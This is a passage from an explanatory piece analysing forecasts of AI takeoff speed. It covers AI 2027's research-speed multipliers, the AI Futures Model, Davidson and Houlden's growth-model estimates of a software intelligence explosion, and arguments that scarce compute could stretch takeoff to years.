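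In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland called the human-only times the method's biggest weakness. It is hard to know how to ask anyone about them, because nobody has watched people improve an AI that was already better at AI research than they were.

### From human years to calendar months

The crudest conversion divides the time humans alone would need to cross each gap by the speed multiplier at the start of that gap. A gap that would take humans four years takes 9.6 months at five times the speed. Adding up the results for all the gaps gives a takeoff of 23 months.

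But AI improves within each gap, so the multiplier rises along the way. If it grows by the same percentage with each unit of research completed, the calendar time is:

T = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) ÷ ln(m₂/m₁)

Here H is the human-only time, and m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at the start and end of the gap. The gap from superhuman coder to SAR takes 4 × (0.20 − 0.04) ÷ 1.61, or 0.40 years. The first two years of human research take 3.3 months, and the last two take 1.5.

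| Gap | Human-only time | Multiplier | Months if the multiplier stays at its starting value | Months if it rises | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 0.3 years (3.6 months) |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 0.3 years (3.6 months) |
| SIAR to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 0.16 years (1.9 months) |

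With rising multipliers the three gaps add up to just over ten months, less than half the crude estimate.

Kokotajlo and Lifland say only that they interpolated the multiplier "exponentially". This could also mean that the multiplier grows by a fixed percentage each week, however much research gets done. The gaps would then take 3.9, 2.3 and 1.4 months. Their simulated medians for the two later gaps match the formula above, not the weekly version.

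The simulated median for the gap from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is shorter than 4.8 months, mainly because the simulation includes a 15% chance that there is no gap. That chance lowers the median time humans alone would need from 4 years to about 3.4. The formula then gives 0.34 years, or about 4 months, which rounds to the published 0.3 years.

The simulated medians for the individual steps add up to nine months, yet the median date for superintelligence is 13 months after the superhuman coder. This is because a few very long possible outcomes can push the median of a total above the sum of the medians. Suppose two independent steps are each equally likely to take one, two or six months. Each has a median of two months, but the median for both together is seven, because one long step is enough to make the total long. The scenario puts superintelligence in December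 2027, closer to the simple sum, because its authors kept adjusting the forecast after fixing the story's dates.

### Why coding 100 times faster makes research only 5 times faster

A superhuman coder works at least thirty times faster than the best human coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding as a whole would go about 100 times faster, because the company could run extra copies and because most human coders are not as good as the best. But experiments would still take time to run, and people would have to interpret the results and choose what to try next. Most of the benefit would come from making better use of the company's chips.

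A company normally divides its chips among several projects. If it gave its best team all of them instead of a fifth, that team might work only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit mostly idle while people wrote code. If coding were almost instant, the team could start a new experiment as soon as the last one finished, and work about five times faster. The company could then concentrate its chips on the most urgent project.

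| Effect of a superhuman coder | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Catching bugs and stopping failed experiments early | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Designing more informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these guesses give a speed-up of about 5.8, which they reduced to 5.

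### What the surveys asked

For a SAR, multiplying separate effects in the same way gave a 417-fold speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and relied on surveys instead.

In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median estimate was that their work would go at 0.6 times its current speed with a tenth of the computing power. AI 2027 lowers this to 0.4 because researchers at the leading companies depend more on large experiments. If everyone at a company worked thirty times faster, each hour of work would have a thirtieth of the usual computing power. Extending the 0.4 figure to a thirtyfold cut, AI 2027 estimates that research would go at 22% of that thirtyfold speed, or about 7 times the current speed. Its formula actually gives 26%, or nearly 8 times the current speed. Using the poll's own median would have given about 14 times.

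AI 2027 then multiplied by 3, a guess at the effect of having thirty times as many workers, and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best. The 2.5 came from asking eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company matched its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and AI 2027 used the square root of that because a real company already has a mixture of good and excellent people. After a reduction for the copies' lack of diversity, the result was 26.

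A separate survey asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine thirty copies of every colleague, each working thirty times faster. They estimated that overall progress would be 1.5 to 20 times faster, with a typical answer of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that typical answer because about half of overall progress came from growing computing power, which the imagined copies would not speed up. They then multiplied the result by the same 2.5 for quality, which gave about 24.

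The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, since both figures contain the same answer from the same eight people.

The higher multipliers also depend on this group. Its median estimate was that a company of its best researchers would go 3.25 times faster than a company of median ones, counting only differences in the ability to choose and interpret experiments. A SIAR is two such steps above a SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so its multiplier is 250, ten times the SAR's. For superintelligence, AI 2027 raises the multiplier eightfold, to 2,000, after allowing for diminishing returns.

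### Which guesses matter most

Doubling one of the human-only times would lengthen takeoff modestly. If the gap from superhuman coder to SAR were eight human years instead of four, takeoff would last 15 months instead of 10. Doubling the 95 years would add only two months, because by then research would be hundreds of times faster.

It matters much more whether the multiplier keeps rising after AI matches the best human researchers. If it stayed at 25, going from SAR to SIAR would take nine months, going from SIAR to superintelligence would take almost four years, and the whole takeoff would last five years. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the multiplier to keep rising because the best researchers seem far better than the median ones, with no sign that they are near a limit. That is a reasonable argument for some further improvement, but it gives little support for any particular multiplier.

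The forecast is also sensitive to the estimate that people would need five years to get AI from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's. If they needed ten, the formula would give 60 years of human research from SAR to SIAR and 560 from SIAR to superintelligence. Takeoff would then last 27 months, even if the gap from superhuman coder to SAR stayed the same.

This guess amounts to assuming a value for r, the returns to research. In this forecast, r is how many times the multiplier doubles when the total amount of research doubles. The five-year guess implies an r of about 4, and a ten-year guess would imply about 2.3. Davidson's best guess for a similar quantity was 2 in 2022 and fell to 1.2 by the time of the forecast.

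Kokotajlo and Lifland think Davidson's method misses part of the gain. It mainly measures how much less computing power newer software needs to match an older AI. But newer software can also do things that older software couldn't do with any amount of computing power, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for a billion years and still lose to the best chess programs. They concede that this gain is harder to measure.

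Rejecting the estimate of 417 matters just as much. Accepting it and raising the later multipliers in proportion would have cut the time from SAR to superintelligence to ten days. There were some grounds for rejecting it, because the five employees in the separate survey also estimated individual effects, and these multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct answer of 5. But the multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder comes from the same method as the 417, so it may be too high as well. Halving it would lengthen takeoff from ten months to 13.

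A few professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. Their median for the gap from SAR to SIAR was 11.5 years of human research, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but they expected the gap to last a year instead of 0.3 years. So they must have expected AI to speed up research much less than Kokotajlo and Lifland did.

The pair also considered the Amdahl's law objection, that the steps AI can't speed up will limit the whole process. They replied that better-chosen experiments would get more out of the slow steps. In December 2025, they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there was too little evidence to settle the question by extrapolation.

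### The model that replaced it

By then the group had published a replacement, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model simulates AI progress continuously, with the same equations before and after each milestone, and lets computing power keep growing.

The simulation has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, which can replace a company's coding staff but doesn't have to be thirty times faster. The model forecasts when this will happen by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The second stage ends with a SAR, and the third covers everything after that.

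The stages after the automated coder depend mainly on research taste, which is skill at setting a research direction, choosing experiments and learning from their results. The model calculates a company's total research effort by multiplying its research taste by the number of experiments it can run. If taste doubles, the same chips produce twice as much useful research.

Faster coding has a more limited effect because a company has only so many chips for experiments, even once code is nearly instant. Lifland told AXRP that, as he remembered it, even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times faster in the model. Research taste must have a limit too, but Lifland expects it to be further off, so he thinks a very fast takeoff would come mostly from better taste.

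Better taste leads to better software, which in turn gives AI better taste. Whether this loop speeds up depends on two numbers, M and beta. M is how many orders of magnitude research effort grows when software becomes ten times more efficient. Beta is how many orders of magnitude the stock of past research must grow for that tenfold gain. If M is larger than beta, each improvement comes faster than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

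With Lifland's median settings, M is about 0.25 and beta about 0.32. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency then multiplies research effort by about 1.8, but the stock of research has to roughly double to produce the next tenfold gain, so the loop gradually slows.

In the old forecast, each doubling of the AI speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, that ratio is 1.2 if only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes four months, six doublings would take about a year at the old ratio and more than three years at the new one.

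The simulation results vary widely around the median. According to the AI Futures Project, successive doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the acceleration was at least as strong as in the old forecast. Growing computing power and better coding also help, so AI can reach superintelligence even if improvements in taste alone would not sustain the acceleration.

### Takeoff lengths in the new model

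With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model's median time from automated coder to superintelligence was more than three years. The median in *AI 2027* was about one year, measured from a more demanding starting point. Extremely long takeoffs were also less likely in the new model, because computing power keeps growing even when software progress slows.

Lifland thought this was too slow, because the model leaves out hardware and economic automation. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median date for TED-AI was 1.5 years earlier than the model's, even though his median for the automated coder was 1.5 years later. Together, these differences shorten the gap between the two milestones by three years, which is a large change to make by judgement. Lifland also expected companies with plenty of AI labour to move towards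 research that needs fewer chips.

In the AXRP interview, published in August 2026, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with about a 20% chance of more than ten years. His median from automated coder to TED-AI was about 15 months.

The model also links the length of takeoff to its starting date. Among the simulations that produced a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerated more strongly than the old forecast, twice the share among all simulations. This is partly because the group assumed that settings that make coding improve quickly tend to go with ones that do the same for research taste. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right. If the automated coder arrives late, companies will have accumulated far more chips, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

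METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives some idea of what happens without superhuman taste. It uses conservative assumptions, yet in most of its simulations AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035. Its author suspects that extremely powerful AI will arrive on "medium" timelines even without the full coding automation and superhuman taste in the AI Futures Model. If that is right, superhuman taste has more effect on whether this takes months or years than on whether it happens at all.

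The new model is better grounded than the old one in some respects, although it did not predict the acceleration of 2026. The group chose beta by fitting the model to AI progress since the 2010s. They estimated M by combining surveys about the difference between median and top researchers with data on how quickly AI passed through the human range in other skills.

Most of the difference between the old and new takeoff forecasts comes from how fast the group expects AI's research taste to improve. Lifland told AXRP that this had hardly been studied, at least in public. He suggested testing how well successive AI systems can predict the results of experiments.

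## What does an economic growth model of AI software predict?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, takes a simpler approach than modelling research taste. It estimates how much research it has taken in the past to make software twice as good, and uses that estimate in a standard model from the economics of growth. In this model, AI able to do all of AI research has a 57% chance of making at least three years of ordinary progress within one year, even if nobody adds any chips.

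The model starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster. Davidson and Houlden consider this AI weaker than AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and probably closer to its superhuman coder. The model measures how many years of ordinary progress fit into one calendar year, not the time to reach an endpoint such as superintelligence. It defines an ordinary year of progress as a tenfold gain in effective compute, less than Lifland's estimate of 28-fold.

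### Three equations and one rule

S stands for the level of software, L for the research labour that AI supplies, C for the computing power available for experiments, and R for the total research input. Leaving out some constants of scale, the model is:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L = d × S

Software improves faster when more research goes into it. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. A higher β means improvements get harder to find more quickly as software gets better. Research input combines labour and computing power, and α is the weight on labour. Labour is proportional to software because AI does all the research and better software provides more labour. Computing power stays constant.

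Putting the second and third equations into the first and dividing by S gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = constant × S^(λα − β)

The time software takes to double is inversely proportional to its growth rate. So when S doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the last one. Davidson and Houlden define p as λα and r as λα/β. Since β then equals p/r, the rule becomes:

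next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Doubling the software doubles the AI labour. At the median values of 0.3 for p and 1.2 for r, this makes research 23% faster (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23), but the next doubling is 19% harder because β is 0.25. The faster research slightly outweighs the added difficulty, so each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the one before.

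### A fizzle and an explosion

Daniel Eth and Davidson made the argument about r in an earlier Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They illustrate it with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software is efficient enough to run two such AIs on the same chips.

Suppose each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. Two AIs then have to write six papers, which takes three months, and four AIs have to write 18, which takes four and a half. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would take eight months in total. The tipping point is when each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to an r of 1.

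Eth and Davidson then worked out example timelines, starting from a doubling time of one month. If r is 0.7, software still improves about 30-fold in the first year before slowing much further. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days.

Those figures set p at 1, which leaves out duplicated work and the limited help that labour gives when computing power is fixed. If p is instead 0.3, Davidson and Houlden's median, and r is 3, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last instead of 63%, and the endless series of doublings takes 7.7 months instead of 2.7. So p strongly affects how quickly progress speeds up, though r determines whether it speeds up at all.

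### The four inputs

Nobody knows any of the inputs precisely, so Davidson and Houlden drew them at random from ranges and ran the model many times.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of ordinary progress before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Speed gained from more labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

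For every parameter except the limits, ranges that span the same ratio are equally likely, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 8 is as likely as one between 8 and 32. This gives r a 58% chance of being above 1.

The estimate of the initial speed-up draws on much of the same evidence as AI 2027's multipliers. The survey answers behind those multipliers imply a speed-up of between 10 and 28 when converted into software progress. Davidson and Houlden's equations give 15, because having thirty times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8 times, and having them think thirty times faster speeds it up a further 5.5 times.

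They chose a median of 8, lower than all of these, because weaker AI will already have made some of the easier improvements by the time research is fully automated. That is a sensible reason to go lower, but it doesn't determine how much lower.

There is less evidence for p. Its median is the product of two factors, 0.6 for duplicated work and 0.5 for labour's share of software progress. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the 0.6.

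### How 1.4 became 1.2

The best data on r come from image recognition, where Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling), 1.6 for game-playing AI and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson guessed that r for AI software as a whole was between 1 and 4, then lowered that range to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would stay fixed.

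Davidson and Houlden started from the image-recognition figure and adjusted it five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains made after the main training run (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware on which to find easy gains (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
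| Easy improvements get used up by about 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The factor of 2 converts capability into numbers of workers. Small machine learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to 1.7 doublings of the number of AI researchers, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how quickly efficiency doubles in image recognition. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months. OpenAI found 16 months by measuring the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance. This method leaves out gains that appear only on larger hardware.

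For the last step, they assumed that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches them. Three orders of magnitude of progress before full automation would then lower r by about 0.5.

The final value is close to 1 because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out, so changing one step can change the prediction from an explosion to a fizzle or the reverse. The value would be about 0.6 without the factor of 2 for capability, and about 2.1 without the hardware-scale adjustment.

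Davidson has since found a reason to doubt the factor of 2. In a LessWrong discussion of the model, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he calculated that his median inputs imply research goes four times faster when effective compute grows tenfold. A new calculation from AI 2027's survey and Greenblatt's estimates gave a speedup of only 2.2 times. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Greenblatt assumed that some of the compute would go to running more and faster copies, but Davidson accepted that he might have given too much weight to smarter AI.

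The allowance for fixed computing power also looks small. If labour and computing power matter equally, as the median inputs assume, and both grew at the same rate in the past, r should fall by half at that step, from 4 to 2, and the final value would be about 0.8. How far labour can replace computing power is disputed, but Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI cut r by much more than Davidson and Houlden do. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they used figures from OpenAI, where computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. That gives an r of just under 1 if labour and computing power grow together, which they divide by three if computing power is fixed.

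Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in any of these estimates, including their own. Counting papers on language models misses ideas borrowed from other fields, and counting one company's staff misses academic research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would raise r. They also point out that economists designed this growth model for economies in which inputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas here the number of researchers would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

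### Can a crowd replace a genius?

The model represents all progress as a single number, S. An improvement doubles S if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the same AI. Using a single number is convenient, but people disagree about which way it biases the model's predictions.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats models of this kind that count only efficiency gains as "something of a lower bound". AI could also use its research time to become more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was more productive. Davidson and Houlden include gains in intelligence by treating them as additional copies of the AI, so their version already captures some of this effect.

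Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sees a problem with treating extra copies as a substitute for ability. That would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks and separates efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a chip supplies, from capability, the share of tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, progress eventually has to wait for the tasks that only people can do, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed supply of AI labour over more and more tasks. In this model, an explosion requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

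Tadepalli uses data up to 2026 to estimate the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerates without limit in 49% of the simulations. This is close to Davidson and Houlden's 58% chance that r starts above 1, but Tadepalli doesn't model the computing power needed for experiments, and including it could lower the 49%. The biggest unknown is how fast efficiency is improving now. Progress accelerates without limit in none of the simulations in the fifth where efficiency improves slowest, and in 85% of those in the fifth where it improves fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

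Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether the loop can already sustain itself with people still involved. They measure AI's ability with an index from Epoch AI, and estimate that each additional point would have to make AI research 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Since coding agents arrived, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, and that figure is rising. This result is compatible with the Forethought model, which starts only after AI has taken over the work that people still do.

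### The median case, worked through

Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months. They started from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, shortened that to six months to include gains made after training, and then to three because greater capability is worth more than extra copies. An eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time from three months to 11.4 days.

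They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. With computing power fixed, three years of overall progress therefore takes six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings at four doublings a year.

If every doubling took 11.4 days, 24 of them would take nine months. With r fixed at 1.2, each doubling would take 3.4% less time than the last, and all 24 would take 6.2 months. If r never fell, infinitely many doublings would fit inside 11 months, which is impossible. The model therefore lowers r by the same amount with each doubling, so that r reaches zero when software can't improve any further.

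How much this slows progress depends on how many doublings remain, and the published description is inconsistent about that number. A footnote converts years to doublings at four a year, which puts the median limit of 11 years at 44 doublings and the most distant limit, 16 years, at 64. Ten years of overall progress takes 80 doublings, so no simulation could have reached it under that conversion, yet 18% did so within a single year. The simulations presumably used eight doublings per year of overall progress, which puts the median limit at 88.

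| Assumption about r | Time for three years of progress |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 (constant pace) | 9 months |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 6.2 months |
| Falls from 1.2 to zero over 88 doublings | 7.3 months |
| Falls from 1.2 to zero over 44 doublings | 10 months |

If 88 doublings remain, r drops below 1 after about 15 of them. The fastest doubling takes eight and a half days, and later ones take longer. If 44 remain, r drops below 1 after about seven, and the whole stretch takes longer than it would have at a constant pace. In the median case, then, most of the gain comes from the initial eightfold speed-up, and self-improvement adds little.

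If the pace of progress is constant, the assumed three-month doubling time does not affect how long the takeoff lasts. Chan and colleagues, who use the same growth equation, cite a newer estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. A different doubling time changes how many doublings make up three years of progress, but six years of software progress made eight times faster still takes nine months.

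The initial speed-up matters far more, since doubling it halves every length of time in the model. With the other inputs at their medians and 88 doublings to the limit, the three years of progress take under two months if the initial speed-up is 32 and almost two and a half years if it is 2. The result is even more sensitive to r. If r starts at 3.6, the 24 doublings take less than three months. If it starts at 0.4, they take more than a century, although software still doubles about eight times in the first year, roughly matching the combined progress of software and hardware in an ordinary year.

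### What the simulations found

| Ordinary progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden advise against taking more than one digit of these percentages seriously. They add that 30 years of progress in one year would need either an enormous further gain in efficiency or a completely new approach to AI.

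About seven in ten of the simulations that fit three years of progress into one year also fit it into four months. Inputs that make progress fast often make it very fast, because a high initial speed-up shortens every doubling and a high r shortens the later ones further.

Years of progress don't translate directly into the length of a takeoff. Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. Drawing on Greenblatt's estimates, Davidson and Houlden suggest that six years of progress would turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones. Each would be about three times as far above the top expert as the top expert is above the median expert, compared with twice as far in the AI Futures Project's standard for superintelligence. But the earlier comparison with Greenblatt's forecast, which measured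 AI against a whole profession, implies that superintelligence would take about nine orders of magnitude, or nine years of progress in this model.

On either reading, the chance of getting there within a year of full automation through software progress alone is between 18%, the chance of making ten years of progress in that time, and 57%, the chance of making three. If getting there takes nine years of progress, the chance would be close to 18%. Continued growth in computing power would raise the chance on either reading.

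AI 2027's forecast is faster than most of these simulations. By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median.

### Starting from weaker AI

The model's main version applies the whole initial speed-up at once. Real automation would be more gradual, because AI research involves varied tasks, some so long that data on them accumulates slowly. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) considers anything from months to decades possible for the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress.

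Davidson and Houlden therefore ran a "gradual boost" version that starts with the AI of the time, which speeds up software progress by 10%. Over five years the boost grows to its full size, a factor of between 2 and 32. The chance of ten years of progress within one year rose from 17% to 32%, and within four months from 12% to 24%. These chances rose even though a gradual boost might be expected to soften the explosion, because weaker AI gets to the easy improvements first. The chance of three years of progress within one year barely changed, at 59%.

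This is because they also changed the inputs. The main version starts with a lower r and a nearer limit, to allow for progress made before full automation. The gradual version simulates that progress, so they raised the median r to 1.7 and the median distance to the limit to 14 years. Davidson explained in the LessWrong discussion that with the same inputs, the gradual version would have produced a slower takeoff. The higher figures therefore show how much the result depends on r and the limit, and are weak evidence that gradual automation speeds up progress.

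These percentages also describe the fastest year or four months of each simulation, whenever that period occurs. Someone who measures the takeoff from the 10% boost could include up to five years before that period, and would report a much longer takeoff.

### How much better can software get?

The estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches its limits is the weakest of the four inputs. Davidson and Houlden based it on a comparison between AI and the human brain. A brain performs roughly 10^24 operations over 30 years of learning. They assumed that training the first AI to automate research would take 10^28 operations, so matching human learning would be a ten-thousandfold improvement, or four orders of magnitude. They widened this to a range of two to six orders of magnitude to allow for uncertainty.

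Human learning could also be far from the best possible. A brain has about 10^14 connections but only about a billion seconds of experience, which is much too little data for its size by the rules AI companies use to balance model size against training data. Correcting that might make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. Better data might multiply efficiency by another 3 to 300, and escaping the brain's physical constraints by another 3 to 100. Further guesses cover the variation between people, better learning algorithms and closer coordination between copies. Multiplied together, the guesses put the limit 4 to 14 orders of magnitude beyond the brain. The upper figure was cut to 10 because 14 seemed extreme. Including the gap between AI and the brain, the total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

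In the LessWrong discussion, one critic asked why better learning algorithms should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson agreed that this part was "especially ungrounded". He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess, then had others review the guesses. He conceded that the range should probably be much wider.

Davidson had thought the high end implausible partly because Epoch AI had never found training efficiency improving by much more than a factor of 100 at a fixed level of ability. Another commenter replied that this record tracks the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability, which can't fall forever. The commenter said it doesn't show how much ability a fixed amount of computing power could eventually provide, and noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson accepted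 that the reply weakened his argument.

He then reran the model with the upper limit raised by six orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, because most simulations reach that pace well before the limit matters. The chance of ten years in one year rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years in four months rose from roughly zero to about 10%. Uncertainty about the limit therefore has little effect on the forecast of a few years' progress in one year, but it leaves the odds of much faster progress close to unknown.

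The steady decline in r is also a guess. Returns might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, which would allow a much longer acceleration. They might also collapse early if many of the remaining improvements depend on experiments too large for a fixed stock of chips.

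## Could scarce computing power stretch takeoff to years?

Forecasts of a takeoff lasting months assume that an enormous number of AI researchers could do useful work with roughly as many chips as a few thousand people use today. But AI researchers have to test their ideas in experiments, which take computing power. If a company's chips are already busy, extra researchers might only add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

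Davidson disagrees with this argument but sets it out in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). AI researchers would speed up progress for a while by cutting waste from their experiments. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement would need more experiments than the last. Once the experiments were as efficient as possible, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow.

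### How easily labour can replace chips

How soon this happens depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If a taxi firm has one car per driver, hiring more drivers adds no journeys, so the elasticity between drivers and cars is zero. If a farmer can clear weeds by hand or with herbicide, the elasticity between labour and herbicide is high, because more of one can make up for less of the other. More exactly, if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing power per worker.

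The standard formula is:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the speed of research, K is the computing power for experiments and L is the research labour, each set to 1 at today's level. Davidson sets the weight α to 0.5, so labour and computing power matter equally at the start. If the elasticity σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the square root of K × L. Greenblatt's estimate and the Davidson–Houlden model both assume an elasticity of 1.

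If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the speed has a ceiling. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, so with K fixed at 1 the speed can't exceed 0.5^(1/ρ).

The Davidson–Houlden model starts by replacing each researcher with 30 AIs that think 30 times faster, which is 900 times as much labour. The table shows the formula's results for that much labour and a fixed stock of chips. The last column gives the time needed for nine years of ordinary progress if research stays at the speed in the third column. Nine years is roughly the distance to superintelligence in that model. As before, software supplies half of ordinary progress, so software alone has to make 18 years' worth of progress at its ordinary rate.

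| Elasticity (σ) | ρ | Speed with 900 times the labour | Ceiling on speed | Time for nine years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.6 | 300 | None | 3 weeks |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | None | 7 months |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 | 13 months |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 | 21 months |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 9 years |

Raising the elasticity from 0.7 to 1 would shorten takeoff from years to months. At 0.71, even unlimited labour would raise the speed only from 4.8 to 5.7, and nine years of progress would still take more than three years. All these times leave out duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would both lengthen takeoff.

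However, the number of chips is unlikely to stay fixed for three years, and in this formula the ceiling rises in proportion to computing power. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a company with unlimited AI labour and an elasticity of 0.71 would make nine years of progress in about 14 months. This assumes that the company uses the new chips for experiments and that the experiments don't have to get bigger.

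### Erdil and Barnett's case for an early fizzle

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that a software-only explosion would be short. They knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so they looked at other industries. In American manufacturing, the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. They say an elasticity that low in AI research would end the explosion before software became even ten times more efficient.

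Davidson couldn't work out where that last claim came from. A ceiling on speed doesn't by itself limit the total gain. If software normally takes two years to become ten times more efficient, it would take less than five months at five times that speed. For the explosion to end before then, improvements would also have to become much harder to find very quickly.

Erdil and Barnett also note that, among the kinds of software they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though they accept that it can't show whether labour could replace experiments. They also point out that better programming tools had already automated much of the coding in research without causing a surge in discoveries, but they made this observation before the acceleration of 2026.

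They expect AI to spread through ordinary jobs before research, because research also involves long projects, coordination with colleagues and, in many sciences, laboratory equipment. A larger economy would then build the chips for further progress. People would lose their jobs to AI over several years or even decades.

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, software progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He called his arguments "not very strong" and thought that if they failed, a software-only explosion was about as likely as not.

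Erdil also doubted that AI labour would be so abundant. He wrote that computers were about a thousand times faster than people at translation, but less than ten times faster at longer tasks such as compiling a research report. If the AIs were ten times faster than people instead of thirty, the company would have 300 times as much labour instead of 900. This would cut the speed-up from 30 to 17 at an elasticity of 1, but only from 4.8 to 4.4 at an elasticity of 0.71, because chips would already be the main limit.

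### Why Davidson expects a weaker bottleneck

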